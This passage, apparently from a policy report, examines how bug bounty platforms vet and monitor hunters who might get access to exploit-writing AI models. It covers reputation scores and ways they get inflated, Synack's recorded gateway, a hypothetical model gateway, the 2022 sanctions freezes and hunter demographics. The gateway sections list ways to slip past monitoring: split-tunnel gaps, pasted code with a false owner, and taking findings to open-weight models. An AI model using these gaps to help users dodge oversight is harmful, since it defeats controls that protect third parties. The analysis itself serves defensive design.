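The strength of that incentive depends on how much a hunter would lose and how likely they are to be caught. For example, a hunter who earns $20,000 a year from bounties and expects to continue for three more years would lose $60,000 if banned. If misuse has a one-in-four chance of being discovered, the expected loss is $15,000, half of what GitHub pays a VIP for a single critical flaw. Prosecution would add to the loss, and most people also have moral reasons not to commit crimes. Still, the bounty income at stake is often small. Of the 115 hunters who told Akgul and colleagues their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000.

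A hunter who misuses an AI model risks that income only if the developer reports the misuse to the platform.

Hunters who depend on invitations may also keep quiet when a client treats them badly. In *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it?*, a hunter complained that confidentiality rules prevent people from warning each other about unfair private programs. A hunter with a spotless record may therefore be careful, or may have learned not to argue. If a platform also controlled access to AI models, hunters would have even more to lose by complaining.

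### Scores that are bought, shared or inflated

Someone who buys an established account doesn't have to build a record and may go unnoticed until the platform next checks their identity.

Hunters can also share credit legitimately. On HackerOne, each collaborator on a report receives the full points for its verdict, while bounty points depend on each person's share of the bounty. If five people collaborate on a report that is resolved, each gains seven points. A weak or dishonest partner can therefore build Reputation largely through other people's work.

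Some hunters have earned points from reports of little use. Bugcrowd stopped giving points for duplicate reports of P3 and P4 flaws because hunters were "harvesting" well-known, easily found problems, and it acknowledged that these points didn't necessarily reflect skill. Clients' staff are another weak point because they decide the verdicts on reports. HackerOne's rules for its own bounty program exclude reports about influencing a score by manipulating a client's staff, so it evidently knows this is possible.

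Scores based on money are harder to inflate, because a client has to pay for every increase. Clear already has its $15,000 minimum, and since July 2026 Microsoft has ranked hunters on its bounty leaderboards by total awards instead of points.

AI may do more than any of these tricks to weaken the argument that reputation is hard to earn, because it makes real bugs easier to find. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Lee, who runs the company's triage operations, says that historical data help it distinguish trusted, experienced hunters from new accounts that rely only on automated tools. That works only until a new account has built its own history through a few months of valid AI-assisted reports.

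Points earned before AI tools became good should therefore count for more. The cutoff can't be exact, since Lee dates the end of a "human-only" era to January 2026, but Zheng and colleagues cite complaints about AI-written reports from May 2025. A developer could still ask a platform how much of an applicant's record predates, say, 2025. Giving older points more weight would favor veterans over talented newcomers, who already struggle to get access.

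A high score also identifies people who would make capable attackers, because finding a serious flaw takes much the same skill whether the finder reports it or exploits it. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that exploiting bugs became more attractive when programs were frustrating to deal with. That is only one person out of 24, and the hunter didn't claim to have exploited any, but the remark shows that someone with a good record can still be tempted to do so.

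The risk from an approved user is the probability of misuse multiplied by the damage that misuse would do. A long bug bounty record probably makes misuse less likely, but the skill behind it raises the potential damage. Skilled hunters may gain less from a hacking model than beginners because they can already write exploits, but they are also better able to use it against difficult targets. Nobody has published data showing which effect is larger.

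### How to find out

A platform could use its existing records to test whether reputation scores predict misconduct. It would take each hunter's scores on a particular day, then count confirmed misconduct over the following year, with separate totals for out-of-scope testing, leaks and data theft. It would have to compare hunters with similar access and monitoring, because high scorers receive more invitations and so have more opportunities to break the rules, and closer monitoring catches more misconduct.

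An AI developer could run the same test on its approved users by recording their platform scores when they apply and later checking which users it banned.

Either study would need many people, because serious misconduct is probably rare. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* people misbehaves, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After a year without incident among 300 high-scoring hunters, the misuse rate could still be as high as about 1%. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 hunters and no incidents. It would also need a comparison group of approved users with low scores to learn whether the score had made any difference.

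## Testing through a monitored gateway

Platforms use scores and background checks to try to predict how a hunter will behave. They can also watch hunters while they work. Synack vets each member of its closed team at length, then requires them to test through a gateway, a controlled network route that it records and can shut off.

### How Synack picks its hunters

In a talk recorded by Stanford eCorner (2016), one of Synack's founders named trust as the first problem to solve before businesses would accept crowdsourced testing. Synack therefore began vetting its hunters. Because they lived in 40 countries, it hired outside firms to help.

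Applicants to the Synack Red Team, as the company calls its pool, must use their legal names. Synack doesn't accept people who work for other bug bounty companies. Synack gives the steps in this order:

1. a résumé review
2. a waiting list, from which Synack takes people whose skills and region match what clients need
3. a private hacking test on the training site Hack The Box
4. an interview, including some required declarations
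5. identity and background checks
6. training in the platform's tools and rules

A few advanced certificates let an applicant skip the first three steps, but none replaces the interview or the checks.

Synack has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, according to its *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*, and TechIntelPro's *Synack Highlights Human AI Security at Gartner Summit* gave the same rate in June 2026. The rate doesn't show how many people Synack rejected as untrustworthy, because admission also depends on a skills test and a waiting list that varies with demand. Synack concedes that building trust at scale is "never a flawless process".

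Synack's pool of hunters is small. The company reported more than 1,500 in January 2024 and gave the same figure in 2026, while HackerOne advertises a community of a million. Synack's hunters must do a minimum amount of work each year to stay active. For public-sector work, Synack has recruited only citizens of the Five Eyes countries.

Synack does not run public programs that pay bounties. It says they could encourage unethical hacking or provide cover for it, as happened when Uber paid its two intruders.

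Clients don't normally learn who tested their systems. Under Synack's *End User Agreement for GSA Orders*, which covers purchases by US government agencies, the agency accepts that Synack will not reveal its hunters' identities. This is close to delegated vetting, because the agency relies on Synack to know who the hunters are, although it also gets a record of their activity.

### What Synack records

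Synack's gateway, LaunchPoint, is a virtual private network (VPN) that routes a hunter's traffic to the client through Synack's servers. According to a Synack data sheet (2023), hunters sign in to LaunchPoint for all testing, and it captures every packet of network data. Hunters work remotely on virtual desktops that Synack owns, so test data stays on Synack's machines.

The client can see which sites and addresses hunters have tested, how many hunters took part and how many hours they spent. Test traffic comes from a predictable range of addresses, which helps the client's security staff tell it apart from a real attack. If something goes wrong, the client can pause the assessment with one click. Synack then shuts down the infrastructure behind the test and notifies the hunters within seconds. Synack's staff also monitor hunters' behavior and can remove a hunter from the team immediately.

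Most of this is Synack's description of its own product, but the US government has examined parts of it. A privacy assessment by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes the Synack portal as a single place to control assessment traffic. HHS also sponsored Synack's application to FedRAMP, the government's security assessment program for cloud services. FedRAMP has certified Synack at its Moderate level since December 19, 2023. Bugcrowd has since reached the same level, according to TechIntelPro's *Bugcrowd Achieves FedRAMP Moderate Authorization*.

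The certification is good evidence that Synack protects the data it collects, but much weaker evidence that monitoring prevents misconduct. Showing that would require figures on how often LaunchPoint detected rule violations.

### Gateways as an option

HackerOne and Bugcrowd use gateways only for some programs. Both rely on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and hunters install its WARP app. Bugcrowd says it added its gateway in April 2025 and extended it to clients' internal networks that July. Cloudflare calls the approach "zero trust", meaning that the system authenticates every connection instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.

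| | Synack | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | The whole Red Team | Invited hunters on Gateway programs | Hunters on some engagements |
| What it records | Full packets | Full web addresses, times, the hunter's email alias, amount of data sent | Full web addresses, times, the hunter's email address |
| What the client can stop | An assessment | One hunter or a whole program | One hunter or one target |
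| Logs | Synack can delete sensitive client data after testing | HackerOne deletes its copy a year after the program ends; the client may keep one | Client can import up to 30 days of activity |

The fields in HackerOne's *Gateway Traffic Logs* don't include page contents. If a hunter requested 5,000 customers' orders in a row, the client could see each request and how much data came back, but would need its own records to identify the customers.

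HackerOne's *Gateway FAQs* explains that the system uses a split tunnel, so it logs only traffic to systems in a program's scope. That protects hunters' privacy, but it leaves out any testing of systems outside the scope, which would worry an AI developer most. Oscar, the hunter in the previous section who kept testing forbidden systems, could do so over his ordinary internet connection without appearing in the gateway's logs. An older HackerOne VPN could also run as a full tunnel, which recorded everything the computer sent, so HackerOne warned hunters not to log in to their bank accounts while it was running.

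Bugcrowd's gateway has a similar gap. According to Bugcrowd's *Accessing Targets with Cloudflare Zero Trust Client*, the targets may still be reachable from the public internet, so Bugcrowd enforces use of the gateway by refusing reports from hunters who bypass it. This works on hunters who want to be paid, but it doesn't stop a thief who never intended to file a report.

### Prediction and observation

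HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security* (2020), a set of slides, lists the company's VPN under "Hacker Vetting", next to reputation scores and background checks. But vetting uses a person's past to estimate what they will do before the platform can know, while a gateway like the VPN gives the platform evidence of what they are doing now. A gateway could therefore stop some misusers whom a criminal record check misses, without anyone having to predict who they are.

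A monitored gateway can prevent harm only if someone or something reacts in time. Automatically blocking forbidden destinations does this, but recording traffic for later review mostly deters harm, since a hunter can copy a customer database before anyone stops the test. Deterrence also depends on the identity check, because a log entry is of little use if the account is registered under a false name.

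A gateway is also much more effective when it is the only way in. Hunters can bypass a gateway to a public website because the site has many other entrances. An internal network may have only one entrance, as may an AI model that runs solely on its developer's computers. A model gateway could therefore be stricter than most of the network gateways that platforms run today.

### One session through a model gateway

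A network gateway carries traffic to a target, while a model gateway would carry the hunter's prompts and the model's answers and tool calls (commands the model uses to run programs or contact other computers). The system described here is hypothetical, but several of its parts exist.

Suppose the hunter from the first section who found a flaw in a shop's order page logs in to the platform with a hardware key and selects the shop's program. The platform confirms that the hunter's identity check is current and that they are still allowed in the program. It then opens a workspace like Synack's virtual desktops and loads the program's scope, which includes the shop's website but not its payment processor. Bugcrowd already lets clients' AI agents retrieve a program's scope and brief automatically.

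The hunter asks the model whether the order page exposes other people's data. The model proposes to log in with one test account and request an order that belongs to another. The gateway checks that the address is in scope, allows the request and logs it. It would block a request to the payment company, whether the hunter had asked for it or the model had generated it unprompted. Cloudflare already offers a rule that blocks some tool calls unless they arrive through an approved portal.

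The test works, and the hunter asks for a script that downloads every order to show how serious the flaw is. The gateway holds this request for a person to review. The reviewer refuses because two test accounts are enough to prove the flaw. Bugcrowd uses "attack approval chains" in its red team engagements, where operators need permission for certain steps.

At the end, the hunter receives a draft report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a short demonstration. The rest of the model's output stays in the workspace, which the platform deletes after triage.

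A stricter version would remove the conversation, so the hunter would choose a target and get back only finished findings. Synack's AI agent, Sara, already works much like this for clients. Synack's *Human-validated AI pentesting* offered a trial until August 2026 in which Sara tested only approved targets and Synack's hunters checked its findings. Those clients are testing their own systems, so permission is much easier to establish than it would be for an independent hunter.

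If the gateway returns only findings, it limits what hunters can take away, but it also wastes much of their skill because they can't steer the model toward a promising lead. And a good finding includes a demonstration, which is itself an exploit. That exploit is useless elsewhere if the flaw is in the shop's own code, but if the flaw is in widely used software, it may work against everyone who runs the same version.

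Under Anthropic's current rules, the first version would be an unconstrained product, which Anthropic doesn't yet approve. The second could get only Defense Access, which doesn't include exploit development.

### Where the design breaks

A list of permitted addresses captures only part of a program's scope. When the Hack the Army researcher strayed into an internal military network, a gateway that checked only destinations might have recorded only permitted requests to the public recruiting site. Scopes also include rules about conduct, such as how much customer data a hunter may look at, which are harder to enforce automatically.

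Some work doesn't involve a live target. A hunter can download software and search it for flaws on a computer with no internet connection, where a network gateway records nothing. A model gateway would still receive whatever the hunter pasted into a prompt, but it might not be able to identify the code's owner. A hunter working on the shop's bounty program could paste in code from a hospital's system and say it came from the shop.

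Hunters can also take the model's answers with them. A virtual desktop can block copying and downloads, but it can't stop someone from photographing the screen. A hunter could learn about a flaw through the gateway, then write the exploit at home with an open-weight model. The gateway slows this down and records who saw the flaw first, which would help investigate any attack that followed.

The gateway's logs would themselves be a security risk because they would contain details of clients' unfixed flaws, often with customer data from the tests that revealed them. Anyone who stole the logs could attack many companies at once. If the platform, the developer and the client each kept a copy, a thief could steal them from any of the three. Deleting logs quickly reduces that risk, but it also removes evidence of misuse discovered months later.

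Someone then has to review the logs. A sample dashboard in Synack's data sheet shows 63 hunters signed up and 1,431 hours of testing. One full-time reviewer would need about 36 weeks to watch all of it. Automatic filters would reduce the work, but most of their alarms would be false. Suppose that ten of 10,000 model sessions involve misuse, and a filter flags nine of those ten along with 2% of the honest ones. Reviewers would have to examine about 209 sessions to find the nine, which would take 52 hours at 15 minutes each. That is manageable, but about 200 of those sessions would belong to honest hunters, whose work would be interrupted or read by a stranger.

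Someone must also pay for the system. Freeit (2026), a reseller, lists a Synack tier with up to three VPN connections at $85,000 a year. Companies buy this tier for their own use, and most of the hunters who reported their bounty income to Akgul and colleagues earn too little to pay a meaningful share of that price.

Hunters also have reason to object because their methods are how they earn a living. On its setup page, HackerOne tells hunters that it will use Gateway data only for a few purposes, including debugging and improving its services, and that clients may retain the data "for compliance and auditing". In its FAQ for clients, HackerOne lists another use, the client's "own AI/ML projects". Synack's agreement with government clients lets it use data generated during its services to improve its products, and Synack advertises Sara as trained on its 13-year dataset of exploitable vulnerabilities.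 That dataset may not include recorded traffic, but hunters could reasonably fear that a log of their prompts, which shows how they think as well as what they found, would help train their replacement. A platform that wanted their cooperation would need to rule out such training in the contract.

### What a platform would add to the developer's own monitoring

A bug bounty platform's advantage in monitoring is that it knows what a hunter has permission to test, which an AI developer can't tell from the conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI already monitor prompts and outputs, so a platform that only repeated this monitoring would add expense and create another store of secrets.

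The platform can also see which reports a hunter submitted after a session. If the session uncovered a critical flaw and no report reached the client, somebody could ask why. This should be a question rather than a ban, because the finding may have been a duplicate or turned out to be wrong. The two companies would have to combine their records to notice a missing report, since the developer has the session and the platform has the reports.

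The platform doesn't need to carry the prompts to provide either benefit. It could send the developer a signed statement that a particular hunter may test particular systems until a certain date, and withdraw it if the client pauses the program. The developer would enforce the limit on tool calls that run on its own servers. For tests run from the hunter's computer, it would still need the platform's network gateway, with the gaps already described. The prompts would stay in one place, and the developer would know which hunter had permission. This arrangement would work only if the hunter had no other access to the model, since someone with a separate Daybreak Blue account could send forbidden requests through it.

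## Sanctions screening and the 2022 account freezes

Sanctions rules can shut out a hunter who has passed every check described so far. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, HackerOne stopped paying hunters in Russia and Belarus. It also told some hunters in Ukraine that it had paused all dealings with them.

### How sanctions apply to a bounty

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most American sanctions and publishes lists of people, companies and banks. US companies may not pay anyone on the main list. Other sanctions apply to a whole territory. Under comprehensive sanctions, virtually every transaction needs a license, while targeted sanctions restrict dealings with particular industries, companies or people, according to the University of Kentucky's *OFAC Sanctioned Countries*.

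A bounty is payment for a service, so an embargo on a territory covers it even if the hunter isn't on a sanctions list. Giving the hunter an account is also a service. Separately, the US Commerce Department's export controls restrict which software and technology can go to a country. In early 2022 the department extended its new controls on Russia to Belarus and severely limited an exception for encryption products, according to Wilson Sonsini's *License Exception ENC Severely Limited for Exports to Russia and Belarus*.

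Sanctions on Russia were harder to apply than those on Iran because the United States had sanctioned many Russian banks, companies and officials without banning every payment to people living in Russia. The university's chart lists both countries under comprehensive sanctions, so a compliance officer using it would turn away hunters whom the platform could lawfully pay. Such charts also go out of date. This one includes Syria, but the United States ended its broad sanctions on Syria in mid-2025.

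### Signup, location and payout

Screening starts with hunters' own assurances. By opening an account, a hunter assures HackerOne that they are not using it in violation of US, British or EU sanctions. Intigriti's *Researcher Terms & Conditions* require a similar assurance. A sanctioned person could lie, so platforms also need evidence.

Bugcrowd's *Guide to working with hackers* describes screening against global watchlists and an option for clients to restrict a program by location. Some companies also set their own rules. JPMorgan Chase excludes residents of countries under US trade restrictions and any reports sent from those countries, so a Spanish hunter who files a report while visiting Cuba would break its rules.

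The platform learns the most about a hunter at payout, when it collects their home address, nationality and bank details. In *Receiving payments*, HackerOne tells hunters to check whether their bank is on OFAC's list, because it can't send a transfer to a listed bank. Hunters who are not under sanctions themselves can therefore go unpaid because their bank is listed.

If HackerOne has "reason to believe" that a hunter is breaking the law, it can end their access immediately. It then holds the hunter's rewards until they provide information that supports a lawful claim, and they may lose the money if they can't.

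### Why platforms block more people than they must

OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* covers strict liability, the rule that a company can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned person. Under the main US sanctions statute, the maximum civil penalty is more than $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger.

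Suppose a platform earns $200 from a $1,000 bounty, and it alone would bear a $300,000 penalty if the payment were unlawful. Paying a doubtful group of hunters is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 1,500 of the payments would be unlawful. Penalties for small accidental violations are usually much lower than the maximum, but even at $20,000 the threshold is one in 100. A lawyer's opinion on a single hunter could also cost more than the $200 at stake. Hunters bear most of the cost when a platform wrongly refuses to pay them.

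Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* show the difference between legal duty and caution. Google refuses reports or rewards for people on sanctions lists or in sanctioned territories. It then adds that it no longer pays anyone in Russia, "due to administrative difficulties". The caution also spreads beyond American companies. Secuna, a platform in the Philippines, excluded hunters from countries under US export restrictions, according to Dumanhug (2019), in *How do you screen security researchers?*

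### March 2022, day by day

When the war began, only parts of Ukraine were under a US embargo. The United States had embargoed Crimea in 2014 and the self-proclaimed republics in Donetsk and Luhansk on February 21, 2022, three days before the invasion.

In early March, HackerOne's chief executive, Mickos, announced that the company would withdraw programs for clients in Russia, Belarus and the occupied areas of Ukraine. On March 2, HackerOne began matching donations to UNICEF. Mickos also tweeted that rewards earned by hackers in sanctioned areas would go to UNICEF, which the affected hunters took to mean that HackerOne would give away their wages.

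Hunters then began to share an email in which HackerOne told people in Ukraine, Russia or Belarus that "all communications and transactions have been paused for the time being".

On March 13, security researcher Bob Diachenko tweeted that HackerOne had stopped paying bounties worth about $3,000. Slashdot's *Ukraine Ethical Hackers Bewildered as HackerOne Bug Bounty Platform Said To Halt* carried a report that HackerOne had also removed Clear status, which requires a background check, from all Ukrainian accounts. According to GBHackers, several researchers depended on bounties to support their families.

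On Monday, March 14, Mickos said the restrictions were for sanctioned regions, meaning Russia and Belarus, but didn't clearly explain whether they also applied to Ukrainians. He deleted the tweet about UNICEF and wrote "I misspoke". HackerOne would donate a hunter's reward only if the hunter told it to, and its own gifts to UNICEF came from company funds.

On March 15, 2022, HackerOne's security chief, Chris Evans, apologized to Ukrainian hackers for "poor communication" and promised a list of answers within 24 hours, according to Vumetric's *HackerOne apologizes to Ukrainian hackers for mistakenly blocking payouts* (2022). Evans said HackerOne had not blocked lawful payments to Ukraine, and blamed delays in its payment systems. Ukrainians could withdraw their earnings again. Vladimir Metnëw, a Ukrainian hacker who had posted emails saying that HackerOne had revoked his access because of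 sanctions, confirmed that he could withdraw his money, according to The Daily Swig's *HackerOne lifts 'sanctions' against Ukrainian hackers*.

In its published answers, HackerOne explained that stricter screening had disrupted some payment channels. It had also sent its 15 Ukrainian Clear hunters a "poorly worded" message about additional background screening, which it now promised to speed up. It maintained that it had not suspended any Ukrainians.

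Evans's denial is hard to reconcile with an email announcing that transactions had been paused. Perhaps staff sent a message meant for the occupied regions to hunters across Ukraine, and slow payments then made the pause seem real. Hunters in Ukraine couldn't access their money during an invasion, and several had to complain publicly before HackerOne corrected the mistake.

On March 25, 2022, HackerOne disabled the bug bounty program of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, and froze the funds for flaws already reported, according to Vumetric's *HackerOne kicks Kaspersky’s bug bounty program off its platform* (2022). Hunters anywhere in the world who were waiting for a Kaspersky bounty could therefore have gone unpaid. The US government did not sanction Kaspersky's leaders until June 2024.

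### Money on hold

The apology changed little for bug hunters in Russia and Belarus. HackerOne still let them report flaws but withheld their bounties, and its two main competitors also withheld payments.

| | HackerOne | Intigriti | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for holding payments | US sanctions and export controls | SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and PayPal had suspended operations in the region | Bank requirements and US embargoes |
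| What would happen to the money | Separate accounts until the law allows payment | Reserved for at least two years, or until Intigriti can pay | Held until Bugcrowd can transfer it |

Intigriti gave the clearest account of its reasoning. It refused to exclude Russian hunters without "a clear legal basis", and noted that many of them did not support the war. But it let individual clients exclude them, and it suspended the programs of clients in Russia and Belarus. It would not look for other ways to pay hunters, such as cryptocurrency, because that might look like sanctions evasion.

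None of the three companies told The Stack exactly which sanctions provision prevented payment, according to its article *HackerOne apologises to Ukrainian hackers after bounty freeze row, CEO deletes Tweet*. A Belarusian hunter pointed out that only a few of the country's banks had lost access to SWIFT. G5 Cyber Security's *Sanctions Halt Rewards for Bug Hunters in Belarus, Russia* describes another hunter in Belarus who opposed the war and whose only income was bounties. Critics warned that unpaid hunters might publish flaws or sell them to criminals.

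Holding the money is fairer than giving it away, but the platforms' ordinary rules don't suit a long war. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* cancel any reward that is undeliverable for six months. HackerOne lets hunters postpone a payout for only nine months, because it isn't a financial institution and regulations limit how it can hold money. Intigriti's two-year minimum holding period for the first frozen bounties ended in 2024. None of these companies' statements gives the total frozen or the share eventually paid.

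HackenProof, a platform then based in Estonia, took a different approach. It planned a search for critical flaws in both Ukrainian and Russian government systems to strengthen Ukraine's defenses, according to The Daily Swig's *New web targets for the discerning hacker*. Some hackers feared that this would escalate the conflict.

### Russian platforms and hunters who left

Russia's own platforms grew quickly after the freezes. Bug Bounty RU had opened in February 2021. The security company Positive Technologies launched Standoff 365 Bug Bounty in May 2022, and BI.ZONE followed that August. The three had 20,000 hunters in 2023, according to researcher Sarah Wiedemar's CSO Online article *Bug bounty programs take root in Russia with possible far-reaching implications*. Standoff 365 hosted 70 programs within two years, and Russian banks, retailers and technology companies became clients.

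Slashdot's *Bug Bounty Programs Take Root In Russia* quotes Wiedemar's argument that these companies were filling a vacuum left by the uncertainty Russians faced on Western platforms. That is probably part of the explanation, but Russian companies had lost their programs there too, so demand for a domestic service would have risen even if no hunter had switched. The 20,000 figure doesn't show how many hunters the freezes displaced, because it may include beginners and people registered on more than one platform.

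The move matters for vetting because Western companies are unlikely to consult the platform where a hunter's newer work is recorded. Someone who built a good record on HackerOne until 2022 and then worked through BI.ZONE would look inactive to an AI developer.

A Russian hunter who settles in Serbia and opens a bank account there could become eligible again, because Google's rule covers people "located in Russia" and HackerOne's 2022 restrictions depended on where hunters lived. But HackerOne also collects nationality, and the hunter may still have only a Russian passport to show. There seem to be no published figures on how many hunters emigrated or got their frozen money after doing so.

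The rules have since tightened in some respects. In June 2024 the United States banned certain IT services to Russia and added new limits on software exports, according to Davis Polk's *United States expands secondary sanctions and other restrictions on Russia*. Under HackerOne's 2026 identity rule, a hunter whose document Veriff doesn't support can't submit a report to a paid program, whereas in 2022 a hunter in a sanctioned region could at least submit one and wait for the money.

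### Nationality and access to AI models

A broker between hunters and an AI developer would have to apply several sets of rules. If Intigriti vetted hunters for Anthropic, Intigriti would follow EU and Belgian law, while Anthropic would remain subject to US law. Anthropic would also expect Intigriti to respect Anthropic's list of supported countries. A hunter would get access only if none of these rules excluded them, so adding a broker could shrink the pool of eligible people but not enlarge it.

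In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer their models in Russia, Belarus, mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. These restrictions go well beyond the embargoes, since the United States has only targeted sanctions on Hong Kong and no general ban on paying people in China. A hunter in Hong Kong can therefore be eligible for bounties on an American platform but not for access to these companies' models. Anthropic may ban even a verified user whose account was created from an unsupported location, according to the Claude Help Center. In September 2025 it also excluded companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate.

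Future rules could make citizenship matter more. US export controls can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country. If the US government put hacking models under such controls, the Russian hunter in Serbia might lose access again without having moved.

Governments may intend these exclusions. They want to keep tools for writing exploits away from hostile states, and a state can pressure people who live within its reach, even honest researchers with spotless records on HackerOne. This concern has a precedent in the US investigation of Kaspersky, which concluded that the company had facilitated Russian cyber intelligence activities in the United States. The Pentagon also limited its first bounty to US persons, even though the sites were public.

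This argument is stronger for AI models than for bounties. When a platform pays a Russian hunter for a flaw in an American company's website, the company gets to fix the flaw. Refusing payment deprives the company of future reports and makes other buyers more attractive to the hunter. When a developer gives the same hunter a model that writes exploits, the hunter gets the capability first, and any benefit to defenders depends on how the hunter uses it.

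A rule that excludes people by country does little to stop a well-funded intelligence service, which can buy an account in another country or use an open-weight model. It stops honest individuals much more reliably, because they apply under their own names.

The case for exclusion also depends on excluding the right people, which HackerOne failed to do in 2022. If an AI developer had relied on Clear status at the time, removing it could have cut off 15 vetted Ukrainians from defensive tools in the first weeks of the war. A broker could reduce this risk by recording a sanctions hold separately from a hunter's conduct and background check. It could also tell the developer which rule applies and when someone will review the decision. A hunter who moved, or whose region was removed from a sanctions list, could then regain access without proving their honesty again.

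## Who the hunters are

The number of people a nationality rule excludes depends on where hunters live. Most information about hunters' location, age, gender and jobs comes from surveys by the platforms, which use the results to advertise their communities to clients.

### Accounts, active hunters and earners

Platforms often quote their number of registered accounts. HackerOne advertises a million, Intigriti's *The Ethical Hacker Insights Report 2024* (2024) gives 150,000, and YesWeHack (2026) gives about 130,000. YesWeHack calls these people "fully vetted testers" at one point in its report, although it seems to verify hunters mainly so that it can pay them.

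Most accounts submit few valid reports or none. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports between July 2025 and June 2026. Even if each came from a different person, fewer than one account in ten would have submitted a valid report that year. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019* (2019), the platform then had more than 450,000 registered hackers and had received a little over 120,000 valid reports in total, so at least 70% of the accounts had probably never submitted one.

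Few hunters earn much. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to only 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600. HackerOne's hunters received $81 million in a year, and the top 100 earned $31.8 million between them, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). If both figures cover the same 12 months, which Red Hot Cyber doesn't make clear, the top 100 received 39% of the money.

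Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses 23 months of older HackerOne data with a similar pattern. The top 1% of hunters submitted bugs to an average of nearly five programs each and also found the most valuable bugs.

Invitations probably add to the concentration. Only 9% of programs on YesWeHack are public, and they attract 35% of all reports. Points can unlock invitations to the other 91%, which often pay more and have fewer duplicates because fewer hunters are looking. A hunter who gets ahead is therefore more likely to stay ahead. One YesWeHack hunter, rabhi, has topped the annual leaderboard seven years in a row while holding a full-time job, and has more than three times the all-time points of the runner-up. That takes great skill, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much invitations helped.

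Newcomers may find it harder to catch up. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that it will become harder to earn money from routine bugs as automated tools find them. Total payouts still rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, but a beginner is more likely to start with a routine bug than with a subtle flaw in a company's refund process.

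### What the surveys show

Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures, based on more than 2,000 responses from hackers on its platform. YesWeHack received responses from 245 hunters, about one in 500 of its accounts. HackerOne surveyed 408 active researchers in summer 2026, but its published summary has no breakdown by country, age or gender.

None of the three companies mentions drawing a random sample, so the results may overrepresent people who are keen on the platform, though not necessarily experts. Among Bugcrowd's respondents, 61% had been hacking for two years or less, although the company's chief executive described them as "the world's leading hackers".

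India has the most hunters in Bugcrowd's survey, followed by Bangladesh, Egypt, the United States, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Kenya, Indonesia and Turkey. Bugcrowd gives only the ranking. The best available percentages come from a 2018 HackerOne study of 1,698 people, in which India accounted for 23%, the United States for 20%, Russia for 6%, and Pakistan and Britain for 4% each (CircleID, 2018). Russia is not in Bugcrowd's current top ten. The payment freezes of 2022 probably contributed to its absence, though the two platforms may always have differed.

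Most hunters are young men. In Bugcrowd's survey, 94% were male and 5% female, almost the same as in an earlier Bugcrowd survey of 3,493 people. About 92% were 34 or younger, and more than half were between 18 and 24. HackerOne reported in 2019 that 90% of its hackers were under 35, so the age profile has hardly changed. In the newer Bugcrowd survey, 69% had graduated from college, including 16% who had finished graduate school.

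Two-thirds of Bugcrowd's respondents hunt part-time, and 81% of them work in a security-related field, so about 53% of all respondents combine hunting with a security job. Their employers could in principle apply for a less restricted AI model, at least for the employer's own work. The other 47% hunt full-time or have a day job in another field, and many of them would have to apply alone.

On YesWeHack, 38% of hunters hunt full-time. Nearly half of the rest are professional penetration testers or red teamers, and 11% are students. *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) put the part-time share on HackerOne at 82%, so full-time hunting may have become more common, though the two figures come from different platforms. In Intigriti's *The Ethical Hacker Insights Report 2022* (2022), 66% of 1,759 researchers were considering bug bounty hunting as a career.

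### Barriers before the first report

Platform surveys miss people who gave up or never started. Fulton, Katcher and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, came closer to reaching them by interviewing 16 people from marginalized groups who work in vulnerability discovery, a field that includes company security teams as well as bounty hunting. They recruited through support organizations, bug bounty companies, social media and private chat groups, and accepted people from the United States, Canada and Europe.

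Eight of the 16 described sexism, three described racism and three described sexual assault, against themselves or someone close to them. Five said that training was too expensive. Many had trouble finding a mentor without a job in the field, and entry-level jobs were scarce. One had seen supposedly entry-level jobs that required eight years' experience.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are. The researchers note that they mostly reached people who had succeeded in joining the field, so the worst experiences may be missing. The study also doesn't cover Bangladesh, Egypt or Nigeria, where a large share of bounty hunters live.

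Ellis and Stevens interviewed hunters about their working conditions for *Bounty Everything* (2022). They describe bounty hunting as piecework, since hunters earn money per bug and each company decides what counts. They argue that platforms bring in a diverse workforce but deny it the job security and access that a company's own security staff have. *The platformization of cybersecurity* cites their report among several studies that treat hunters as gig workers.

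The point about access also holds for AI models, since only organizations can apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier.

### What each gate removes

The minimum age of 18 for background checks would exclude about 3% of Bugcrowd's respondents. This is the mildest requirement because everyone eventually meets it, although some 17-year-olds are already very good hunters.

The document check excludes people whose identity documents the vendor doesn't support, and no platform publishes how many people this affects. The check may also be harder for transgender hunters, several of whom took part in Fulton and colleagues' study. Their passports may show an old name or photograph, and a check that compares these with their current name and face could reject them.

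Three of the people Fulton and colleagues interviewed used an anonymous handle to avoid discrimination. One didn't want people to identify her as a woman. A hunter can keep such a handle after an identity check if the platform doesn't share the hunter's legal name. But some HackerOne clients can download hunters' full names, so a hunter who is vetted for a sensitive program can lose this protection.

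The *background check* excludes people with certain recent convictions, and everyone in the 15 places where HackerOne can't run one.

Score thresholds exclude far more people. At HackerOne's recent average of about $970 per valid report, a hunter needs 15 or 16 reports to reach Clear's $15,000 minimum. According to Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, only about 12% of hunters earned $20,000 a year at the time of HackerOne's 2018 study. The others could still reach $15,000 over several years.

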